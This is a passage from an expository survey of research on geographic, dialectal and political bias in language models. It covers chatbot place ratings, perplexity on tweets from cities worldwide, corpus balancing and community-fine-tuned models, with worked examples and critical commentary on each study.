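The models described so far only continued a text, but chatbots will also rate places on request. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* with five systems that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro. They gave each chatbot the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 locations and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9.

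The chatbots did well on measurable subjects. Their ratings of average temperature, for example, had a rank correlation of up to 0.89 with the real values. But they also rated residents' intelligence, morality, attractiveness, likability and work ethic. These ratings were higher in places where more infants survive, with a correlation of up to 0.70, and much of Africa ranked near the bottom.

The team summarised this in a bias score:

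B = ρ · MAD · a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the chatbot answered. With a correlation of 0.5, an average distance of 0.8 and a 90 per cent answer rate, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.32. If the chatbot answered only half of the questions, the score would fall to 0.10. The average scores over the five subjects were 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2.

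A low score based only on a model's answers can be misleading, however. GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival, but the correlation was 0.55 when each rating was calculated as an average weighted by the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit. Post-training may have taught GPT-4 Turbo to give almost every place the same safe rating without removing the association.

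*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of places rather than their opinions. It compared ten models, from Google's BERT (2018) to Llama 3, on tasks such as naming a city's country. It also checked which of 4,916 large cities had their own token in each model's vocabulary, which developers build from frequent words and word parts. BERT's vocabulary includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso.

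Another test used distances. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers compared how far apart two cities are in this sense (D_sem) with how far apart they are on the map (D_geo, scaled to run from 0 to 1):

GDI = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo)

If two neighbouring cities have a geographic distance (D_geo) of 0.05 and a semantic distance (D_sem) of 0.40, the index is 1.40/1.05, or about 1.33. A value above 1 means the model represents the cities as further apart than they are. Cities in Africa, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia tended to be isolated from the rest of the world by this measure. Cities in Oceania were close to everywhere else despite the real distances, presumably because so much English text mentions Australia and New Zealand alongside Britain and America.

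Decoupes and colleagues found that BERT was sometimes better at naming countries than Mistral, a model more than 60 times as large. Multilingual models generally did better on Africa and Asia but worse on English-speaking countries. GeoLM, which other researchers had trained further on map data, represented distances much better but almost completely lost the ability to name a city's country. Decoupes and colleagues therefore suggest letting a model look places up in a geographical database when its answer is uncertain.

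It is less clear how much these gaps matter in practice. Several language models sorted 77,000 tweets about 19 natural disasters into categories such as damage and rescue work. They did better on earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico (average scores of 0.87 and 0.85) than on American hurricanes such as Dorian (0.69). The type of disaster seems to have mattered more than the country. But the tweets also differed in detail, and about 85 per cent of the place references in the Ecuadorian tweets named only the country, so they hardly tested local knowledge.

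Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, asked models more than 12,000 questions based on census data, local news and social media, and found that performance depended strongly on the type of data. On questions about census figures, models showed weaknesses in handling numbers, which a tester could mistake for ignorance of the place.

### Twenty million questions to ChatGPT

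Kerche, Zook and Graham ran the largest of these tests, reported in *The silicon gaze* (2026). Between March and May 2025 they put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small model then used in ChatGPT. Each question named two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and they told the model it had to pick one. The questions covered 311 qualities, including safety, how good the bread is and how smelly the people are. They compared 197 countries, as well as selected states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States.

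The model was asked every question twice, with the order of the two places swapped. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other place both times, and got no points if the answers differed. A country that won 120 of its 196 pairings, lost 50 and split 26 would score 70.

Richer countries usually ranked higher. In the ranking for "smarter" people, every high-income country was in the top group and Chad was last. According to a summary from the University of Kentucky, the rankings of neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divisions.

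Kerche and colleagues distinguish five kinds of bias behind such rankings:

| Kind of bias | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model favours places with plenty of easily collected text, mostly in English | France comes first for "artsy" people, and much of Africa comes near the bottom |
| Pattern | The model repeats associations that are common in its training text | Phrases like "smart Finns" raise Finland's rank |
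| Averaging | The model blends varied descriptions into one | The most popular image of a city stands for the whole city |
| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes that sound harmless | "Tall, blond Swedes" |
| Proxy | The model replaces a quality with something countable | The number of UNESCO sites stands for artistic heritage |

These categories are useful as hypotheses, but the audit can't show which of them produced a given ranking. France also came first for bread, which could reflect the amount of English text about baguettes, a common phrase, a stereotype or the quality of the bread. The researchers say that the categories overlap and rest on their own interpretation. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so the researchers couldn't count mentions in it as Schwöbel and colleagues did with the Pile.

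About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions about people, such as who is uglier or more stupid, and least common for questions about society, such as safety or political stability. The researchers suspect that human feedback during post-training taught the model to avoid judging people, though it still ranked their countries.

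Forcing a choice could exaggerate the bias, because a model with only a slight preference still has to pick one option. Repeating a question gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time, but even a slight preference could produce answers this consistent. The researchers also asked ChatGPT which country is the best in the world without forcing a choice. Its long answer gave several ways of ranking countries and listed only high-income countries, most of them Western.

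## Testing language models on tweets from 927 urban areas

Questions about a country test what a model outputs about it, but not how well the model handles what people there write. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) tests the latter with English tweets from 130 countries. The team measured each model's perplexity on the tweets, which is lower when the model predicts them better. They used the tweets only to test the models, not to train them.

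### Making the tweets comparable

The team used tweets from within 25 km of 927 airports (one table in the paper gives 974), each representing the urban area around it. Two language-identification programs identified the English tweets.

Perplexity also depends on the language, the subject and the type of text. If people in Lagos tweeted mostly about football and people in Dallas mostly about the weather, a difference in perplexity might come from the subject rather than the place. The team used only English tweets, which kept the language and the type of text constant. To limit differences in subject, they chose 250 common words, such as "money", "school", "god" and "covid". They avoided purely grammatical words like "the" and purely topical ones like "Biden".

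Each sample contains one tweet for each of the 250 words, all from the same area, and averages 3,910 words. The team built 86,186 samples, including 20,100 from Western Europe, 13,889 from South Asia and only 57 from Brazil.

This controls the subject only loosely, because the tweets average about 16 words and the method fixes just one of them. A tweet containing "school" could be about a Texas football team or India's board exams.

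### From perplexity to standard scores

The team tested two families of models from 2022. Meta trained OPT on English alone, while BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They used three sizes of each, from 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters for OPT and from 560 million to 3 billion for BLOOM. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

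Some models have higher perplexities than others on everything, so the team converted each one to a standard score:

z = (perplexity of the sample − average over all samples) / standard deviation over all samples

Here is an example with four samples and two invented models:

| Sample | Perplexity, small model | Perplexity, large model | Standard score, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −1.00 |
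| B | 40 | 22 | −0.33 |
| C | 40 | 22 | −0.33 |
| D | 70 | 28 | 1.67 |

The small model has an average perplexity of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, so D scores (70 − 45) / 15, or 1.67. The large model has an average of 23 and a standard deviation of 3, so D scores (28 − 23) / 3, which is also 1.67.

The standard scores show whose tweets a model predicts better or worse than average, but not how large the differences are. The small model's perplexity on D is 2.3 times its perplexity on A, while the large model's is only 1.4 times, yet both models have the same standard scores.

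### Where the models fit well and badly

The table gives average standard scores for the largest model in each family. A negative score means a better fit than average.

| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Ireland | −0.61 | −0.73 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| China | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
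| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Most of the 100 cities with the best fit were in North America, and most of the 100 with the worst fit were in India and Southeast Asia. A country's main language did not reliably predict its fit. Under the largest BLOOM model, Argentina, Spain and Mongolia all had a better fit than Australia, and Mexico was in the best group along with the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

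Fit also varied within countries. The standard deviation of the local averages was 0.19 in the United Kingdom and 0.22 in Australia, but 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. An Indian city one standard deviation better than the national average would score about the same as the Australian average. Some of this variation may be noise, because an average from one or two samples is unreliable. The team excluded cities with fewer than ten samples from its lists of the best and worst, but doesn't report doing so for these figures.

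The results seem repeatable. For 153 well-covered areas, the team compared samples from two periods. Five areas differed significantly under OPT and four under BLOOM, both fewer than the eight or so expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The places that were hard to predict were largely the same across models. Scores from different sizes of OPT correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, and correlations between OPT and BLOOM were mostly in the upper 0.80s. Only the smallest BLOOM model differed noticeably. Dunn and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its particular training data changes the overall skew. That is fair for the ranking of places, but standard scores can't show whether the larger models narrowed the gaps, as the large model does in the example above.

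### Wealth, population, air travel and history

The team looked for characteristics of a place that would predict its score. Neither a country's population nor its income per head was clearly related to the score. The slight trend for population came from China and India, and the one for income came from a single outlier. The amount of international air travel, which the team used to measure how well connected each urban area is, didn't predict the score either.

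They also grouped countries by their history with English, following the linguist Braj Kachru. In "inner-circle" countries, such as the United States and Australia, settlers brought English. In "outer-circle" countries, such as India and Kenya, it arrived with colonial rule. In "expanding-circle" countries, such as China and the Netherlands, people learn it mainly to communicate with foreigners.

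The models fitted the inner circle best, but Dunn and colleagues argue that history can't fully explain the pattern. They point to the Netherlands, which they say has a better fit than many outer-circle countries in both model families. This is true of BLOOM, but under OPT the Netherlands scored 0.44, worse than five of the eight outer-circle countries they list.

History explains more of the skew than the paper's description of it as "unpredictable" suggests. In the paper's averages for 21 countries that clearly belong to one circle, the three circles account for about 64 per cent of the variation between countries under OPT and 73 per cent under BLOOM. These countries may not be typical of all 130, but the relationship is much stronger than the one the paper reports for wealth or population.

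Surprisingly, the outer circle averaged 0.56 under OPT and the expanding circle 0.23, even though English is much more common in daily life in India or Nigeria than in China. This may be because India and Nigeria have their own established ways of using English, while people who tweet in English from China may be foreigners or may write textbook English.

### Other reasons for a high perplexity

Dunn and colleagues treat a poor fit as a sign that a population was underrepresented in the training text. In their conference slides, they conclude outright that skew in training data persists in trained models, although they describe the geographic origin of that data as unknown in their paper. Several other factors could also affect a place's perplexity.

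Local names could raise perplexity, as the team acknowledges. "Stuck at Silk Board again" is ordinary English, but a model that has rarely seen this Bengaluru traffic junction mentioned will predict its name badly. That would still suggest a shortage of text about Bengaluru, but not necessarily of text by Indians. Removing names before calculating perplexity would separate the two.

Unfamiliar names may also affect a model's answers less than its perplexity. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found no clear location bias in the accuracy of newer models, including Llama 3 70B, on questions about time and place. It then measured how familiar each place was to a model by the model's perplexity on "I live in" followed by the city and country.

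Another possible explanation is that many tweets mix languages, since a tweet with a few words of Hindi or Tagalog can still pass as English. If Hindi words were the main problem, BLOOM should fit Indian tweets relatively better than OPT, because its training data included Hindi, but India scored 1.13 under BLOOM and 1.06 under OPT. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since people often write Hindi in Latin letters on Twitter, and BLOOM probably learned it mostly in Devanagari script. France improved from 0.61 under OPT to 0.15 under BLOOM, but BLOOM's training on French may not be the reason, since the Netherlands improved by about as much and Dutch isn't one of BLOOM's languages.

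Mongolia and Argentina may have done so well because visitors wrote many of the English tweets there. *Measuring Linguistic Diversity During COVID-19* (2021) found that the mix of languages in tweets changed significantly in 70 countries when the pandemic stopped travel, so visitors do affect such data. If their effect were large, areas with more international air travel might be expected to fit better, but they didn't. However, the total number of travellers is a poor guide to their share of the English tweets, because busy airports also tend to serve large local populations. American or British visitors can't explain the poor fit in India, because their tweets would improve its score.

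Finally, some tweets may be harder for any model to predict. Slang, spelling mistakes and strings of hashtags raise perplexity, while automated weather reports and job advertisements lower it. If such advertisements are more common in American samples, they would improve the American score even if the model were no better at predicting American English. A better test would add a model trained mainly on Indian text. If it predicted Indian tweets as well as OPT predicts American ones, we could rule out the idea that Indian tweets are inherently harder to predict.

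These explanations can all be partly true. The scores are good evidence that the models predict English tweets from India and Southeast Asia less well, but they are weaker evidence of why. Dunn and colleagues also accept that geotagged tweets don't cover every social group in a place. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) examines the distortions in such tweets.

### Comparing tweets with web pages

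Language models learn much of their English from web pages, so tweets could be a less suitable test in some countries than in others. In *Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures*, Dunn (2021) compared tweets with web pages from the same countries for 84 national varieties of nine languages. He ranked three-character sequences by how often they occurred in million-word samples, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, which would be 1 for identical samples.

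For English, the average similarity between a country's tweets and its web pages ranged from 0.43 in Hong Kong to 0.51 in Nigeria. This narrow range suggests that tweets differ from web pages by a similar amount across countries, so the type of text alone is less likely to have produced the skew. However, the type of text affected similarity much more than the country did. English tweets from two different countries had an average similarity of 0.80, far higher than the similarity between tweets and web pages from the same country.

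Dunn also ranked the varieties by how unusual they were. The rankings from tweets and from web pages correlated at 0.453 across all nine languages, but the correlation for English alone (0.428, from 14 varieties) was not statistically significant. He notes that two sources can agree and still both misrepresent a country's residents.

Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, counted 16.65 billion words from web pages and 4.14 billion from tweets. South Asia had 23.3 per cent of the world's people but supplied 2.7 per cent of the web text and 8.0 per cent of the Twitter text. This fits the view that models had little South Asian text to learn from, although the web count excludes .com addresses, which aren't tied to a country.

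They found almost no correlation (0.05) between the amounts of text that countries supplied to the two collections, and thought it unlikely that their methods were the cause. *Mapping Languages* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.554 between the Twitter collection and a later version of the web collection, compared with 0.022 for the earlier version. This casts doubt on their view, because the way researchers gather and clean web pages can greatly change a country's apparent share.

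### American and British English in newer models

The closest equivalent for newer models compares only American and British English, but it avoids most of the problems with tweets. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and built pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. They measured average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

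All ten models had a higher loss on the British version. They included one base model and one post-trained model from each of five families, among them Gemma, Llama and Falcon3. In every family, the gap was larger for the post-trained model. Nayeem and Rafiei caution that this comparison doesn't prove that post-training widened the gap, but the data they examined make this plausible. American forms made up about 76 per cent of the matches in 21 public post-training datasets, and between 73 and 87 per cent of the spellings in the six pretraining collections they checked.

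These results show that a gap between two varieties can appear even when the sentences have the same meaning. The study didn't test Indian or Malaysian English, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for them. British spelling can't explain much of India's poor fit in the airport test, even though it is also common in India, because the United Kingdom had one of the best scores on that test.

*Trans-EnV* (2025) covered more varieties of English. It rewrote test questions in each variety and checked whether models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, still answered correctly. Scores tended to be lower for varieties with fewer speakers, such as Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English, and higher for Australian English. The paper suggests that the amount of pretraining data is a critical factor. In the airport test, by contrast, models fitted tweets from Ireland better than tweets from Australia.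 Many Irish people presumably tweet in near-standard English, while the rewritten questions may contain far more dialect than they would use.

The same kind of imbalance appears in Spanish. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on which words people use in which countries, and they generally did best on Spain. Adjusting the scores for question difficulty weakened the link between difficulty and performance but didn't remove it, so some of the differences between countries may come from the test.

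### Balancing the training text

If some populations are scarce in the training text, developers could choose text in proportion to the number of people who use a language online. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, did this with web pages from Common Crawl to make a set of collections called GeoWAC. They estimated each country's number of online users of a language as follows:

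online users of the language = population × share of people online × language's share of the country's online text

Suppose Alvia has 50 million people, 80 per cent of them online, and writes 90 per cent of its online text in English. That is equivalent to 36 million people writing online only in English. Borea has 200 million people, but only 40 per cent are online and only 20 per cent of its online text is in English, which gives 16 million. Alvia should supply 69 per cent of the two countries' English text and Borea 31 per cent.

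If the web pages contain 900 million English words from Alvia and 100 million from Borea, the program keeps removing text, 1,000 words at a time, from whichever country most exceeds its target. A collection of 300 million words would have about 208 million from Alvia and 92 million from Borea. A collection of 500 million would need 154 million from Borea, which has only 100 million, and the method can't make up the difference because it only removes text.

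English is so common online that a single balanced collection would contain little from the traditional English-speaking countries. Dunn and Adams therefore made three collections of about 2 billion words each, one for each circle. India supplies 39 per cent of the outer-circle collection. Spain supplies 9 per cent of the Spanish collection, though a random selection would have come almost entirely from Spain.

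The published shares don't look proportional to population, however. Ireland and the United States each supply about a quarter of the inner-circle text, although the United States has more than 60 times as many people. Australia supplies only 0.5 per cent. A shortage of text can't explain the American share, because the same project offers a separate American collection of over a billion words. The figures look more like the result of a cap on each country's text, which limits the dominance of the largest sources but doesn't match their populations.

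The project also seems to assign some text to the wrong country. Its data for Liechtenstein, a German-speaking country of about 40,000 people, include 42 million words of Spanish. The project assigns web pages to countries by the ending of their addresses, and people elsewhere can register addresses with many of these endings.

Dunn and Adams compared GeoWAC with an unbalanced web collection. Word frequencies in the unbalanced collection correlated more strongly with those in inner-circle English (0.71) than with those in outer-circle English (0.61), which suggests that the collection favoured the inner circle. They also trained simple models on each collection and compared which words came out as most similar. Here the overlap was slightly lower for the inner circle (0.19) than for the outer (0.21). Neither comparison tests whether a large language model trained on GeoWAC would predict Indian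 tweets better.

A newer approach is to continue training an existing model on a wider range of English. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiaLLM* with about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which has roughly a million words of speech and writing for each of 18 varieties. The extra training lowered all three models' scores on GLUE, a general test of language understanding, from 68.4 to 59.1 for Qwen3, from 52.9 to 46.6 for Llama 3.1 and from 62.8 to 50.6 for Gemma 3. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 became better at distinguishing British, American and other varieties of English, but Gemma 3 became much worse.

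The team then trained the models further to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Human raters recognised the varieties in Llama 3.1's output. One training method directly rewarded the model for using as many typical features of a variety as possible, but the raters didn't judge the resulting text the most authentic.

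## The same model trained on different communities and platforms

The test on tweets near airports found that language models predict Indian English poorly, but it couldn't establish why because nobody had trained a matching model on Indian text. In a controlled experiment, researchers train copies of one model on different text and give every copy the same test, so consistent differences between the copies must come from the text. The experiment with the Nigerian Twitter model worked this way. Most other experiments of this kind compare models trained on text from supporters of different American political parties. They can show how strongly a community's posts influence a model, but not whether the model treats one country as the default for the world.

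### Telling a model where the writer is

In *LMSOC*, Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi (2021), all at Twitter, varied whether a model was given the writer's location. They used 10 million English tweets from ten large American cities, each in a different state. Their model was BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. Along with each tweet, it received a list of numbers representing the user's city. They derived these numbers from a network linking each city to its five nearest neighbours, so nearby cities had similar numbers and the model could make a reasonable guess about a city whose tweets it had not been trained on.

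They compared this version with BERT without a location and with a version that had an arbitrary code for each city. The models had to complete three sentences for users in the 50 largest American cities, at least 40 of which had supplied no training tweets:

- "I reside in the state of …"
- "The most popular NFL team in my state is …"
- "I drive to the city of … for work"

For the first two sentences, the score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's position in the model's list of guesses. Correct answers in 1st, 2nd and 10th place would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. The third sentence has no single correct answer, so the measure is the distance between the model's top city and the user.

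| Version of BERT | State | Football team | Median distance of the city named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No location | 0.28 | 0.03 | 957 km |
| Arbitrary code for each city | 0.41 | 0.03 | 905 km |
| Location numbers based on distance | 0.78 | 0.15 | 178 km |

Arbitrary codes hardly helped with teams, because the model can't learn anything about one Texan city from the code for another. With the distance-based numbers, the correct team rose from about 60th place to 11th on average, but the model still rarely ranked it first. For a user in Austin, its top guesses included "texans" and "houston", but it ranked a full stop, "alabama" and "michigan" higher.

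This supports the idea that a model can give different users different answers if it has a cue about where they are. But all the cities were American, so the experiment shows that location helped the model distinguish Texas from California, and doesn't show whether it would help distinguish the United States from India.

Location data can also help when used only in training. Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, trained models to predict where a post came from, so nobody has to supply a location afterwards. They used tweets and posts from Jodel, a German platform, with the same number of posts from every country in an area, a balance that had helped in preliminary experiments.

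| Countries | Platform | Posts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Germany, Switzerland | Jodel | 15,000 | GermanBERT |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro, Serbia | Twitter | 80,000 | BERTić |
| Denmark, Norway, Sweden | Twitter | 300,000 | ScandiBERT |
| All ten | Both | 50,000 | Multilingual BERT |

For each hidden word, the model had to predict both the word and the post's coordinates. The two errors are on different scales, so one could easily swamp the other. One version of the method therefore learns how much weight to give each:

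total loss = ½ (e^(−a) · W + a) + ½ (e^(−b) · G + b)

W is the loss on the hidden words, G is the average error in longitude and latitude, and training adjusts a and b along with the model. For a given W, the total is lowest when e^(−a) equals 1/W. If W is 2 and G is 8, the word loss gets a weight of 1/2 and the location loss a weight of 1/8, so both count equally.

The comparison models trained on the same posts but predicted only the words. The models that also predicted coordinates were consistently better at locating posts and telling closely related languages apart. Their lead was especially large on tests they took without further training, such as naming the city where someone wrote a post. The extra posts can't explain this lead, because both sets of models had them. These results concern countries, but they measure how well a model recognises regional language, so a model could pass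 every test and still give a Swiss user the German emergency number.

### Republican and Democratic tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) aimed to learn a community's opinions by training a model on its tweets. They started with about a million active American Twitter users. They classed users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then fine-tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.76 million Democratic tweets and another on the same number of Republican tweets.

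The Democratic copy of the model gave "hero" the highest probability as the next word in "Dr. Fauci is a …", at 10.4 per cent. The Republican copy ranked "liar" first, at 3.0 per cent, followed by "joke" and "hero".

A systematic test used a national survey from April 2020, in which 3,080 adults rated 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. The training tweets ran up to the start of the survey. Each model completed a sentence such as "Joe Biden is the …" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored each completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The party whose model had the higher average score was taken to like the person or group more.

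| Method | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 21 |
| GPT-2 without the tweets, told to answer as a member of each party | 23.2 |
| GPT-3, told the same | 28 |
| Sentiment of real tweets containing the surname or group | 28 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on each party's tweets | 29.2 |

The table shows each method with its best prompt, and the GPT-2 results are averages of five runs. Fine-tuning clearly changed GPT-2, which did little better than a constant guess without it. But the fine-tuned models were only slightly better than a search for real tweets, and between 65 and 70 per cent of their completions appeared word for word in the training data. Jiang and colleagues recommend fewer passes through the data for anyone who wants less repetition.

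The test also checks only which party is more favourable, not by how much. Republicans and Democrats in the survey differed by only about 8 per cent in their average rating of Fauci, which seems small next to the contrast between "hero" and "liar". People who follow several politicians from one party and none from the other are probably more partisan than ordinary voters, so the models may exaggerate the divide.

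All of this concerns American politics. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes training similar models for states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts, which would make the method more relevant to questions about place.

### Partisan text from Reddit and the news

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, varied the platform as well as the politics. They built six collections of roughly equal size from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text on Reddit and in news outlets, one for each combination of platform and leaning. They used a classifier to remove posts and articles that seemed hateful, then continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each collection.

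The political compass test uses 62 statements to give a model a social and an economic score, each from −10 (most liberal or left-wing) to +10 (most conservative or right-wing). RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit communities. Most other shifts were much smaller, and training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model to either extreme.

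Training on Reddit data changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. News changed the economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit users argue more about social issues while news outlets report more on the economy. If so, a platform influences a model partly through the subjects it covers, as with the Reddit links in GPT-2's training data.

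Models trained on text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 were mostly further from the centre than models trained on earlier text from the same kinds of source.

The team next turned RoBERTa models into hate-speech detectors by training each on the same labelled examples. The table shows the detectors' scores out of 100 on hate aimed at four groups.

| Extra pretraining text | Black people | Women | Men | White people |
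|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against Black people and women. The paper describes the right-leaning models as better at detecting hate against men and white people, but its results only partly support this. The model trained on right-leaning Reddit text was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men, and the two news models scored almost the same on hate against white people.

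The differences are small, but they matter for the detectors trained on tweets. Differences in annotators' norms can't explain them, because every detector was trained on the same labels. Even pretraining text without obvious hate can slightly change which groups a detector protects.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues combined the predictions of models with different political leanings. Compared with the average for the single models, this raised F1 from 81.0 to 83.6 on one hate-speech dataset and from 86.5 to 90.5 on a misinformation dataset. However, the paper compares the combination only with single models, and a group of models often outperforms its members even if they all learned from similar text. The gain may therefore have little to do with the variety of political views.

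### Germans, Americans and other groups on Reddit

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) compare nationalities as well as political groups. Their training data came from Reddit communities such as r/AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but only Germans are supposed to answer. They kept popular answers of up to 75 words and dropped users who had commented in several related communities. They left the base model, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, unchanged and trained 11 adapters (small sets of additional parameters), one for each of four regions, two political leanings, two sexes and three age groups.

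| Adapter | Questions with answers | Two reputable TV news channels | Favourite food |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 20,000 | CNN and Fox News | Mexican food |
| German | 11,000 | ZDF and ARD | Käsespätzle |
| Latin American | 20,000 | CNN Brasil and TV Globo | Limito de palta |
| Middle Eastern | 20,000 | Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya | Tajine |

The Latin American adapter named two Brazilian channels. This is only one answer, but it looks like a geocentric output on a smaller scale, with one country representing a whole region. When asked about gun laws, the adapter for women answered as an Australian and praised Australia's rules. It picked up a place as well as a sex because its training data specified the writers' sex but not their country.

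These answers don't prove that the model learned national views from the posts. Each prompt included the name of the community, and Llama 2's earlier training presumably covered Germany well enough for it to respond to "AskAGerman" with German channels. Prompting the German adapter with an American community's name would help separate the effect of the posts from that of the prompt. Haller and colleagues also chose between versions of the model mainly by reading its answers. They caution that its "Americans" are Americans who post in one particular Reddit community.

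In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of OpinionGPT, based on Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3, against the World Values Survey. They put 193 questions to the adapters for ten groups, leaving out teenagers, and sampled 500 answers per question. For comparison, they used Phi-3 without adapters, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of the group.

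The adapters matched the survey's distribution of answers more closely than plain Phi-3 did for every group, and more closely than the instruction did for eight of the ten. The fit was worse for the Middle East and for old people, perhaps because few people in either group post on Reddit in English. Instructed models tended to repeat the same stereotyped answer, while the adapters often produced more disagreement than the survey found.

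The adapters did less well at reproducing how opinions correlate across groups. For example, if groups that value family highly also tend to value respect for authority, a faithful set of models should show the same link. Williams and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of suitable questions, once from the survey and once from each set of models. They then measured how closely each set's correlations matched the survey's, with 1 as a perfect match.

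| Source of answers | Match for pairs of questions | Match for pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT adapters | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Phi-3 told to answer as each group | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One random half of the survey compared with the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

A model can therefore get closer to a group on individual questions and still misrepresent how the group's values relate to each other. Each correlation uses only ten group averages, and the groups overlap, since a German respondent may also be a woman and a liberal. But the two halves of the survey agree almost perfectly, so random variation among respondents can't explain the poor match.

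This is the most direct evidence here that Reddit posts can shift a model toward a nationality's views. It is limited to English, and the survey grew out of a European project, so its questions may suit some cultures better than others.

### Word vectors from tweets and Wikipedia

*Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) found weaker prejudices in word vectors trained on tweets than in those trained on Wikipedia, which suggests that social media is not simply a more prejudiced source than edited text. The paper compared word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, from tweets, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, all produced with the same algorithm, GloVe.

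Their measure, the Word Embedding Association Test, needs two sets of words to compare, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), and two sets of attributes, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). For each flower or insect w, it calculates

s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

and then

effect = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both sets

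If s is 0.30 for "tulip", 0.20 for "aster", −0.10 for "ant" and −0.20 for "flea", the average is 0.25 for the flowers and −0.15 for the insects, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.21. The effect is 0.40 / 0.21, or about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. An effect of zero would mean flowers and insects are equally close to the pleasant words.

| Words compared | Attributes | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Tweets |
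|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| European American, African American names (three tests) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 (not significant) |

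Lauscher and Glavaš call this result surprising and conclude that text from ordinary users may be less biased than an encyclopedia. The first two rows suggest another explanation: tweets are short and full of slang, so vectors trained on them may capture every kind of association less clearly. Few people would call it a prejudice to find musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, yet this association is also weaker in the tweets. Its effect fell by 0.5 between Wikipedia and the tweets, while the effects for African American names fell by only 0.1 or 0.2. The link between men and mathematics is absent from the tweets altogether, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

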